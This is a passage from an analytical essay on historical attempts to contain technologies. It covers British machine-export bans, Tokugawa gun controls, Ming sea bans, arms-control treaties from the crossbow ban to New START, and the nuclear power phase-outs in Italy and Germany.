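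The ban also helped foreign machine-makers by keeping out their strongest competitor. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though Gladstone admitted that 1838 was an unusually speculative year. British machine-makers told him that Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its controls. They had an interest in saying so, but the Belgian minister also reported that his country's makers were losing business in the machines that Britain now allowed to be exported.

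The laws may have done more in the eighteenth century, when a few skilled men mattered a great deal. Nobody recorded the artisans who stayed home for fear of losing their property, so the famous emigrants make the law look weaker than it was. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) attributes the timing of the transfer around Philadelphia partly to efforts to hinder it, along with markets and technical difficulties. A delay of a few years for the water frame or the mule seems plausible, but nothing in the record supports a delay of decades.

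Skill also became easier to export as machine tools took over precise work that had once depended on craftsmen, but Britain did not adjust its controls. It had tried for a century to keep artisans from leaving, mostly without success. After 1824 it let both artisans and machine tools leave, while still searching ships for spinning machines. Keeping chip-making technology from rivals today is easier in one respect, because the equipment contains thousands of specialised parts from several countries and is much harder to copy than a spinning machine.

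## Did Japan give up guns and China give up ocean-going ships?

People often cite Japan and China as proof that a society can abandon a powerful technology, since Japan supposedly gave up guns and China its ocean-going ships. But Suleyman counts Tokugawa Japan's resistance to foreign technology as a failure. Bans on textile machines mostly failed because people could use the machines in the next town or country. Going elsewhere was much harder in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867 and closed most of the country to foreigners. Ming China (1368–1644) was far larger and richer than its neighbours.

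Neither country gave up the technology. Japan limited who could make and own guns and how people could use them, but kept well over 100,000. China stopped sending out state fleets and banned private voyages, but smugglers kept sailing.

### How Japan adopted guns

In the usual account, Portuguese travellers brought the first matchlocks, guns fired with a burning cord, to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japan already had simpler handguns, and some historians think Asian traders and pirates had brought matchlocks earlier. By 1545 Japanese smiths were making copies.

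Guns spread fast in Japan because its regional lords, the daimyo, were fighting a long series of civil wars. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, reports that one army brought 10,000 gunners to a battle in 1575, and that Japan landed 40,000 in Korea about twenty years later. Such figures are uncertain. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, thinks the 1575 army probably had fewer guns than people usually say, but estimates that about 30 percent of the Japanese forces in Korea were gunners. At Sekigahara in 1600, the battle that gave the Tokugawa control of the country, one lord's contingent had 1,200 gunners and only 200 archers.

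### Perrin's argument

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made the Japanese case famous with *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He wrote that a civilised country "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" (quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*).

As Watt summarises the book, Japan's retreat from guns began in 1603. The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, had spent their careers mastering the sword and resented peasants who could kill them after a little training with a gun. The government therefore took control of gunmaking and kept output tiny, and people gradually stopped using guns. This lasted until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships in 1853. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), guns disappear in Perrin's account "without ever being officially proscribed".

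Readers quickly connected the story to nuclear weapons. One magazine reviewed the book alongside another on the dangers of nuclear war, under the title *Giving Up the Bomb* (Rain). Perrin disputes the inevitability claim in his afterword, arguing that Japan's experience proves technology is controllable. Watt doubted that an episode from a closed feudal country during a long peace could prove this. Specialists in Japanese history object more fundamentally that the Japanese did not give up guns.

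### What the Tokugawa restricted

The story of Japanese disarmament often starts with the sword hunt of 1588, when the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, draws on decades of work by Japanese historians to argue that the order was mainly about swords and was meant to stop peasants from carrying the weapons that marked out the warrior class. The second article of the order mentions only swords, and other orders let villagers keep guns for hunting. A list of weapons confiscated in Kaga province has 2,613 long and short swords, 160 spears and no guns.

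The Tokugawa controlled guns more seriously, starting with the people who made them. In 1607 they named Nagahama, near Kyoto, the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder. Its smiths could not travel to other provinces, share their methods, or sell guns without first telling the government in Edo, now Tokyo. The government later paid them even when they made no guns, so that they would not need to make illegal ones. This was a sensible use of a chokepoint, but the monopoly was far from complete. Smiths at Sakai, near Osaka, made 3,883 guns in 1653.

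Villagers could own guns for approved purposes, mainly hunting and scaring animals away from crops. In 1661 the government told lords and magistrates around Edo to license hunters and confiscate other guns. The shogun Tsunayoshi extended such controls to the whole country in the 1680s. Villages did much of the checking. Enomoto describes one village that refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because the villagers considered him selfish. They gave the gun to someone they trusted more.

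Surviving counts show how common these guns were:

| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kumamoto domain, main districts | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Kumamoto domain, main districts | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436, among 955 households |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |

In Matsumoto the warriors had only 200 guns, so the peasants were much better armed than their rulers. Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in Japan during the Tokugawa period, most of them left over from the civil wars. The true number may have been much higher, because the estimate is based on the size of the samurai population.

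The most effective restriction was on shooting people. A 1610 order threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords mostly avoided firing on peasants, and peasants who took guns to a protest fired them as signals. The main exception was the uprising at Shimabara and Amakusa in 1637–38, when both sides shot to kill. One lord afterwards confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. But the government removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and his replacement gave the guns back in 1639.

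Samurai did not despise guns either. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro, 2012) shows that samurai carried guns in wedding and funeral processions and made marksmanship one of the traditional martial arts. The claim that the Japanese thought guns were "for cowards alone" comes from a Jesuit who died around 1570, before the largest gun battles.

Perrin's account of innovation is better supported. By 1643 the Japanese knew about the flintlock, which uses a spark instead of a burning cord, but it remained only a diplomatic gift or an object of study. Smiths needed official approval for what they made, farmers needed only a gun that would frighten a boar, and lords cared more about how a gun looked. So gun technology in Japan changed little for about two hundred years, although people continued to own and fire guns.

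### Was it the controls or the peace?

The main alternative explanation is that Japan stopped needing guns for war. The Tokugawa defeated their last major rivals in 1615, and after 1638 the country had no serious civil war until the 1860s. Lords who already had enough guns had little reason to buy more. Lauro attributes the decline in gun production and technology to peace, restrictions and isolation together.

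Production at Sakai gives some idea of how much each mattered. Smiths there made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. In 1688–1704 they made about 500 a year by one account and fewer than 50 by another. Production rose for decades before it fell, partly because farmers and hunters wanted guns they could now legally own, and the restrictions of 1607 did not prevent this growth. If peace alone had caused the decline, production should have fallen soon after 1615 or 1638.

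The steepest falls came after the government tightened the rules around Edo in 1657 and after Tsunayoshi applied them nationwide, which suggests that licensing reduced production. It also reduced ownership in some places. In Kishū domain, a survey counted 6,994 guns for hunting and crop protection, and officials confiscated another 8,013. Enomoto is right that Japan did not give up guns, but the controls did more than regulate how people carried weapons.

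The Sakai figures probably exaggerate the overall decline, though, because village gunsmiths took over much of the trade. Some people also bought unregistered "hidden guns", and officials in the early nineteenth century chose to register these rather than punish the owners. The Nagahama figures are even weaker evidence of a decline. Smiths there reportedly made 387 guns in 1625–1673 and 284 in 1706–1714. Galindo García presents this as a fall, but the later period is much shorter, so if these are totals, production rose from about 8 guns a year to about 32.

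Peace better explains why armies stopped using guns, and the controls probably explain much of the fall in legal gunmaking. The two are hard to separate completely because the controls also helped keep the peace. A lord who wanted to rebel could not easily buy guns at home or abroad. He also had to spend alternate years in Edo at great expense and leave his wife and heir there, in effect as hostages. Gun control was only one part of this system, so we cannot tell how well it would have worked alone.

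### China made two separate decisions

Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven huge expeditions, some as far as East Africa. The popular account that China then abandoned seafaring and outlawed ocean-going ships conflates two decisions that different emperors made for different reasons.

The ban on private voyages came first. In 1371 the Hongwu Emperor, founder of the Ming dynasty, made private foreign trade punishable by death, with exile for the offender's family and neighbours. Foreigners could trade legally only through official missions that brought tribute to the emperor. Officials later destroyed ships and shipyards and blocked ports with rocks and stakes. The court also forbade people to build ocean-going vessels, according to *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019).

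Hongwu worried about pirates and defeated rivals who had fled to sea. Historians have suggested other motives, including protecting the government's monopoly on trade and a Confucian dislike of merchants' wealth. Hongwu wrote the ban into his instructions to his descendants, which probably helped it survive long after the original danger had passed.

Zheng He therefore sailed while private voyages were already illegal. The Yongle Emperor sent him partly to bring overseas trade under government control, not to relax the ban. The state owned the fleets, which cost a great deal, so later emperors did not need a law to end the voyages. They stopped paying for them, which was restraint rather than a ban like Hongwu's.

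The state had good reason not to resume the voyages. Its most dangerous enemies were the Mongols to the north, who captured an emperor in battle in 1449, and large ships were of little use against cavalry. The defeat helps explain why nobody revived the expeditions, but not why they ended, since it came sixteen years after the last voyage.

### Smuggling and the reopening of 1567

The court controlled the state fleet and could easily give it up, but stopping thousands of private traders was much harder. Military officers arranged illegal deals, wealthy coastal families lived off the profits, and many posts for enforcing the ban stood empty. In the 1530s the emperor's most senior adviser, who came from a coastal province, blocked attempts to enforce it. By then smuggling had become more profitable because Japan was mining far more silver, which Chinese merchants wanted.

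In the 1540s an official named Zhu Wan finally tried to enforce the law. In 1548 his forces destroyed Shuangyu, an island port where Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese smugglers met. The court then removed him on charges of unauthorised killings.

The ban also made piracy worse. The raiders of this period were known as *wokou*, or Japanese pirates, but most were Chinese. Many were traders who had lost their legal livelihood. When officials interfered with smuggling, smugglers often turned to robbery and kidnapping. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* gives an estimate of 267 raids during the reign of the Jiajing Emperor (1521–1567).

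Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, tested the connection between the ban and piracy using records from coastal prefectures. They used suitability for silk production as a measure of how much trade a prefecture could have done, and so how much it lost under the ban. When the state enforced the ban strictly, between 1550 and 1567, the rise in pirate attacks was 1.3 times greater in the prefectures better suited to silk. This is consistent with lost trade turning merchants into pirates. But these prefectures may also have had more to steal, which alone could have drawn more raiders during a general outbreak of piracy.

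In 1567 the government legalised private overseas trade from Yuegang, an old smuggling port in Fujian province, though not trade with Japan. Historians have usually seen this as the state giving in to people on the coast. Lim, in *From Haijin to Kaihai*, argues instead that the court had been moving in small steps towards limited legal trade. The court had let the Portuguese settle at Macao in 1557, which fits her view.

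Piracy fell to a low level around the time of the reopening, but legal trade may not have been the only cause. The raids had peaked in 1555, and military campaigns had eliminated many of the pirates' leaders by 1557. The reopening probably helped keep piracy low by giving sailors another way to make a living.

Chinese merchants kept crossing the sea throughout the ban, which lasted almost two centuries, and from the mid-sixteenth century they did as well as any traders in Asian waters. But China lost its largest ships and stopped making its longest voyages. Because smugglers used short routes to Japan and Southeast Asia, they did not need fleets like Zheng He's, and Chinese long-distance shipbuilding and navigation stopped developing.

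### What happened when foreign powers arrived

Both governments could safely let a technology stand still because no nearby state threatened to use a better version against them. The German cities that banned the ribbon loom had competitors nearby, whereas the Tokugawa shoguns, who neglected flintlocks, faced no comparable rival for two centuries. Japan is the stronger example of deliberate control because its government could make lords and villages cooperate. Ming officials could not control their own coast, and they succeeded in holding back the largest ships mainly because no private trader needed such a fleet or could pay for one.

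China's later rulers, the Qing, went further between 1661 and 1683, when they cleared people from the coast to cut off supplies to Ming loyalists on Taiwan. They reopened the ports once they had taken the island. From 1757 they allowed Western trade only under tight restrictions at Guangzhou. Britain forced China to end that system in 1842 by winning the First Opium War.

Some Japanese writers had been calling for foreign weapons since the 1820s, and an 1842 survey of Edo's coastal defences was unfavourable. After Perry arrived in 1853, the shogunate decided that it had to rearm. Japan still had gunsmiths and shooting schools, but its matchlocks could not compete with modern rifles and naval guns.

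Rearming also undermined the Tokugawa shogunate's hold on power, which had rested partly on limiting the lords' weapons. The shogunate could not afford to defend the country alone, so it had to let the lords rearm, and some of them then helped to overthrow it. Howell (2023), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, argues that the new weapons and military reforms helped speed the shogunate's collapse, which came less than fifteen years after Perry's first visit.

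## Which weapons have states held back?

States that face armed rivals have more reason than Tokugawa Japan had to build every weapon they can, so their record is a harder test of containment. Some of their agreements limit only how a weapon may be used. Nuclear treaties mainly limit which states have the bomb, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid anyone to possess them. These efforts have kept nuclear weapons to nine countries and eliminated most chemical stockpiles, but governments have seldom given up a weapon they still thought they needed.

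### The crossbow, poison gas and bombing from the air

Suleyman's list of failed attempts at containment includes the crossbow, which the Catholic Church supposedly banned in 1139. The ban is canon 29 of the Second Lateran Council. In the translation in Medieval Sourcebook's *Tenth Ecumenical Council*, the canon forbids using the "deadly and God-detested art" of slingers and archers against Christians, on pain of anathema, a formal curse that cut the offender off from the Church. Other translators have "crossbowmen" instead of "slingers", but all of them include archers, so the canon did not single out the crossbow. The Sourcebook translation's editor thinks the canon was aimed at shooting contests held for wagers.

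Marek, in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie* (2023), does read the canon as a rule about combat, but finds that it had little effect on medieval armies. Church lawyers held that it did not apply in a just war, and since most rulers believe their own wars are just, little of the ban remained. The case is evidence that a rule with such a large exemption has little effect, not that the crossbow was impossible to contain.

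The gas ban of 1899 also had gaps. Governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound them only in wars with each other, and it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined the war.

France fired tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and Germany fired shells of irritants that October, both to little effect. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the opposing trenches. Germany could claim to have kept to the letter of the Hague declaration because it covered projectiles, not cylinders, although a separate Hague rule banned poison in general. Britain copied the method that September. Later in the war, most gas arrived in artillery and mortar shells, which the declaration had prohibited. 1914-1918-online's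 *Gas Warfare* puts gas casualties at 496,000 for France, Germany, Britain and the United States together. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) gives a similar total of about half a million.

Governments were willing to give up bombing from the air only while they could hardly do it. In 1899 states agreed at The Hague to ban it for five years. The Dutch government's treaty record for the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* shows that the ban ended for every party on 4 September 1905, years before the First World War, which is often said to have overrun it. By the time diplomats renewed the ban in 1907, aircraft had improved and most of the great powers had lost interest. A Red Cross note on the *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia among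 those that did not sign or did not ratify. When Italy became the first country to drop bombs from aeroplanes, in its 1911 war with the Ottoman Empire, the British foreign secretary told the Commons that Italy had never signed (UK Parliament (1911)).

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, formally offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposal through its drafts. The most detailed draft came that March from a group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They did not believe that inspectors could reliably police countries that ran their own nuclear plants, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The authority would spread the plants among several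 countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could veto it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had given up anything of value. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which the Americans would give up their advantage first. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

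At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council never adopted it.

The plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's additions. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses his correspondence to show that he approved adding international inspection to the Soviet position in November 1946, after the Americans had attacked its absence. This looks like a debating move, since Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. On the American side, Zaidi and Dafoe find that Truman's administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating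 for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, months after an American intelligence report had called 1950 the earliest possible date.

### Why bomb fuel is the chokepoint

The superpowers could not agree to disarm, but by the 1960s they did agree that other countries should not have the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and barred all other members from acquiring any. In return, the five promised to help with civilian nuclear power and to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and France and China stayed out until 1992.

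The treaty relies on a physical fact, which is that a bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium ore itself is a poor chokepoint. Wellerstein, in *Nuclear Proliferation*, describes how officials of the wartime American bomb project tried to secure the rights to every significant known deposit, but prospectors went on to find uranium in many other countries. The difficult step comes later. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, while a weapon normally needs about 90 percent. If the enrichment plant leaves 0.3 percent in its waste, the natural uranium needed for each kilogram of weapon-grade product is

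(0.90 − 0.003) / (0.0071 − 0.003) ≈ 219 kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. About 28 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium contains that much, and making it takes roughly 6 tonnes of natural uranium. A large power station uses about thirty times as much every year, so no country would find 6 tonnes hard to get. But separating the isotopes would take several thousand early-model centrifuges about a year. Few firms make the parts, and a plant of that size is hard, though not impossible, to hide. Making a plutonium bomb instead requires a reactor and a heavily shielded plant to extract the plutonium from spent fuel.

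The same plants also make fuel for power stations, which weakens this chokepoint. Enriching uranium to the 4 percent that a typical reactor needs takes at least two-thirds of the work of enriching it to 90 percent. The NPT allows civilian enrichment, so a country can do most of the work legally and under inspection. According to Asterisk, about two dozen countries keep some ability of this kind as a hedge.

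### What inspectors can see

IAEA inspectors compare a country's records of its declared nuclear material with what they count, weigh and sample. They also use seals and cameras to detect anyone moving the material between visits. This works well against a government that wants to take fuel from a known plant, but poorly against one that builds a secret plant. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme as an NPT member, and inspectors uncovered most of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. They also found that North Korea and Romania had secretly extracted plutonium.

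The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access to more places. It is voluntary, and about 140 states have accepted it. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, still thinks that a patient and careful cheater would probably succeed.

Exporters added another barrier after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 that it described as peaceful. The main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed on a list of equipment that they would sell only under inspection. Because the rival sellers made the rules together, they avoided much of the problem Britain had faced when it banned exports of textile machines and buyers turned to Belgian machine-makers. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Of the three, only North Korea has built a bomb, and its first ones used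 plutonium, which can be produced without centrifuges.

### Guarantees and threats

Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons had an ally that promised to defend them. The United States gave such guarantees to its allies in Europe and Asia, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own bloc. In the 1970s the United States also pressured South Korea and Taiwan into giving up work that could have led to weapons, and both were too dependent on the United States to refuse. But Britain and France built their own bombs even though they had a guarantee as members of NATO.

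Sanctions and bombing have had mixed results in stopping nuclear programmes. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Syria did not rebuild, while Iraq expanded its programme in secret. By the time Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent. Sanctions may do more to deter countries from starting a programme than to stop existing ones, but this is hard to verify because nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to begin.

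Robichaud suspects that a shared norm against acquiring nuclear weapons matters even more than guarantees or threats. Almost every country has joined the NPT, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Robichaud's view is plausible, but many of these countries never had the means to build a bomb or an enemy to use it against, so their membership is weak evidence of the norm's strength. Sweden and Australia are better evidence, since both seriously considered building a bomb and probably could have.

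### The count and the forecasts

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (sixteen according to another published summary of the paper), and ten acquired usable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs, which leaves nine armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up Soviet weapons left on their soil.

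Of the 31 countries that looked into the bomb, 22 have no nuclear weapons today. Fourteen never started a programme, seven started one but never got a weapon, and one disarmed. Not all of them chose this freely, since war and inspectors ended Iraq's programme. Most of the 22 stopped before starting a programme, and more than half of the countries that did start one got a weapon.

American officials in the 1960s expected many more:

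| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence Department, early 1963 | Eight new armed states by 1973, making twelve | Two new ones (China and Israel), making six |
| President Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 armed states in the 1970s | Eight at most, counting India and South Africa |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries with the ability and a motive | Three of all the world's countries (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) |

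Later writers sometimes inflate Kennedy's warning. Knox and Squassoni (2021) describe it as a warning of up to 25 new nuclear states, but Kennedy meant the total number. The Defence Department's list was a fairly good guide to which countries wanted the bomb. Four of the eight countries on it eventually acquired one (China, Israel, India and South Africa), while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not.

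Some of the gap between forecast and outcome may be due to overly gloomy forecasts rather than to the treaty. Many forecasters assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation". Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* that analysts with very different views still treat the steady increase in nuclear states as a law of history. That view applies the inevitability claim to nuclear weapons, and it predicted their spread poorly.

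Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons also did not depend on ending the superpowers' arms race, although officials had thought it would. In the mid-1960s the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Johnson, doubted that other countries would forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the race continued. It continued for another two decades, and nearly all of those countries still did not acquire them.

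Even so, the NPT has only slowed the spread of the bomb. Six countries acquired nuclear weapons in the 22 years to 1967, four more in the 39 years after that, and none since North Korea's first test in 2006. Only South Africa has built bombs and then given them all up. The stockpiles of the other states grew rapidly at first. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and by the end of the Cold War, it and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 between them. The world total is now about 12,000. A treaty that bans the weapons outright has been in force since 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

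### Germs without inspectors, chemicals with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

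The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after defectors had described the programme. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could show that they were wrong.

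Biological weapons programmes are harder to inspect than nuclear ones because they have no equivalent of the uranium enrichment plant. The same fermenters can grow anthrax or make vaccines, and a small sample can grow into a large stock in days. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

Countries first banned only the use of chemical weapons, in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. In the Second World War, the European armies had large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably explains this more than the law does. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, all against people who could not retaliate with gas.

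The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, went further by banning possession and setting up an inspectorate. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors watched them destroy it all. The United States finished last, in July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated as much of a weapon stockpiled by major armies.

But inspectors can verify the destruction only of what a country declares. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept some sarin or made more, and its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Most of its other attacks after joining used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that is far less deadly. Disarmament therefore seems to have reduced Syria's ability to carry out chemical attacks, but not to have ended its willingness.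 Russia declared in 2017 that its stocks had been destroyed, and a year later Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury.

No country is known to have used germs in war on a large scale since 1945, so the convention without inspectors looks better when judged by use. This is probably because germs act slowly, drift unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own side, so a general with other options has little use for them. The large Soviet programme shows that a government could want them anyway, and that the convention alone could not stop it from developing them.

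### Restrained or merely unattractive?

"Death dust" was radioactive material meant to be scattered over land or people. Among many other abandoned technologies, Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all worked on such weapons and then gave them up. No treaty required them to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed one in 1979, but it was never adopted.

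The American army took radiological bombs seriously enough to test them in Utah from 1949 to 1952. The tests showed that material radioactive enough to be useful decayed too quickly to store and endangered the crews handling it. Nuclear and chemical weapons could also do similar damage more easily. Radiological bombs therefore look like a poor weapon, and their developers judged them so after testing them. Maas's warning that people too readily assume a cancelled weapon could never have worked is still fair in general.

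Blinding lasers are a better example of restraint. In October 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the ban took effect in 1998. Armies were close to having these weapons. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted system that same month, and a Chinese firm had been offering one for export. Neither country has fielded such a weapon in a war since. But armies gave up little by accepting the ban, because blinding soldiers adds little to being able to shoot them. The ban also allows lasers for aiming and temporary dazzling, and it does not cover blinding as a side effect of a lawful use.

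Restraint may also be temporary. The United States tested engines for a nuclear-powered cruise missile but cancelled the project in 1964. Maas includes such missiles among the weapons that Americans gave up over risks and treaty commitments. In October 2025, Russia announced that it had flown such a missile for thousands of kilometres.

### How long does restraint last?

The 1997 landmine convention bans the use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined, though not the United States, Russia or China, and members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which it used mines heavily, five of Russia's neighbours left the convention: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. The convention had bound Finland and Poland for about 13 years and the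 Baltic states for a little over 20. A country cannot complete its withdrawal while it is at war, so Ukraine announced a "suspension" instead, which the convention does not provide for.

Limits on the largest nuclear arsenals have also ended. A 1987 treaty eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles but collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a new missile of that class. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

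These dates do not suggest that restraint has a fixed lifespan. Most members of the landmine convention have stayed, and the five that left all border Russia. They joined when they felt fairly safe and left when Russia, which had never joined, became more threatening. Great Decisions (2026) similarly describes nuclear non-proliferation as a voluntary restriction that countries keep because they feel safer with it.

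The case for forgoing nuclear weapons is weakening for some American allies. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* reports persistent public support in South Korea and Poland for getting a bomb or sharing an ally's, along with growing doubts about American protection. Ukraine's experience also weakens the case, since it gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for assurances that Russia later broke.

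A treaty can still slow a country that has changed its mind. Members of the landmine convention must give six months' notice before withdrawing, and a country that has destroyed its mines has to make or buy new ones. Building a nuclear weapon would take longer. South Korea has a large nuclear industry but no plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, so even a government determined to arm would first have to build one, probably in view of inspectors. In November 2025 the United States said it would support South Korea's efforts to acquire both technologies for civilian use, which would in time shorten that wait.

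## Which civilian technologies have been slowed or stopped?

Countries have also held back technologies that promised cheap electricity, medical advances or a cooler climate. Some of these restrictions clearly worked. Italy and Germany closed nuclear plants that were still running, and almost every country stopped making the gases that damaged the ozone layer. But several other technologies that people cite as examples of restraint were unprofitable or not yet possible, so restraint only partly explains why nobody used them. Even a restriction that works can be bad policy, and a few of these probably caused more deaths than they prevented.

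### Nuclear power in Italy and Germany

Italy and Germany stopped using nuclear power on their own territory but did not try to stop it from spreading elsewhere. Italy had opened four plants since the early 1960s. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, it held a nuclear referendum on three technical questions. The anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 percent of the vote on each, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Italy closed its last two plants in 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and it planned new reactors. But in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 percent of voters rejected them.

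The €50 billion figure comes from politicians who wanted to build reactors, so it may be too high. Italians also never stopped using nuclear electricity. Italy is among Europe's largest consumers of power from its neighbours' nuclear plants, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

In September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. The law gives the government a year to write rules for reactors but does not authorise any. World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) reports that a group of French and Italian companies hopes to have the first reactor running by 2035, 45 years after the last plants closed. Industry estimates put the cost of one small 300-megawatt reactor at €3 billion to €6 billion, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt. Michele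 Governatori, an energy adviser quoted by ABC News, expects the law to show that few private investors are interested. If he is right, cost would have kept new reactors out of Italy in recent years even without a ban.

Germany's exit is better evidence of restraint because its reactors were cheap to run. Nuclear plants supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity before 2011. In their 2020 working paper on the phase-out, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha assume that a German reactor could produce another megawatt-hour for about $10. The average wholesale price at the time was about $71. The $10 excludes fixed costs such as staff, but the owners clearly had reason to keep the plants open.

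Germans had protested at nuclear sites since the 1970s. The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 banned new reactors and negotiated a gradual phase-out. Angela Merkel's government then extended the life of the newest reactors into the 2030s, but reversed itself after the Fukushima accident, when about 250,000 people protested. It closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors almost at once and planned to close the rest by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, slightly late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies.

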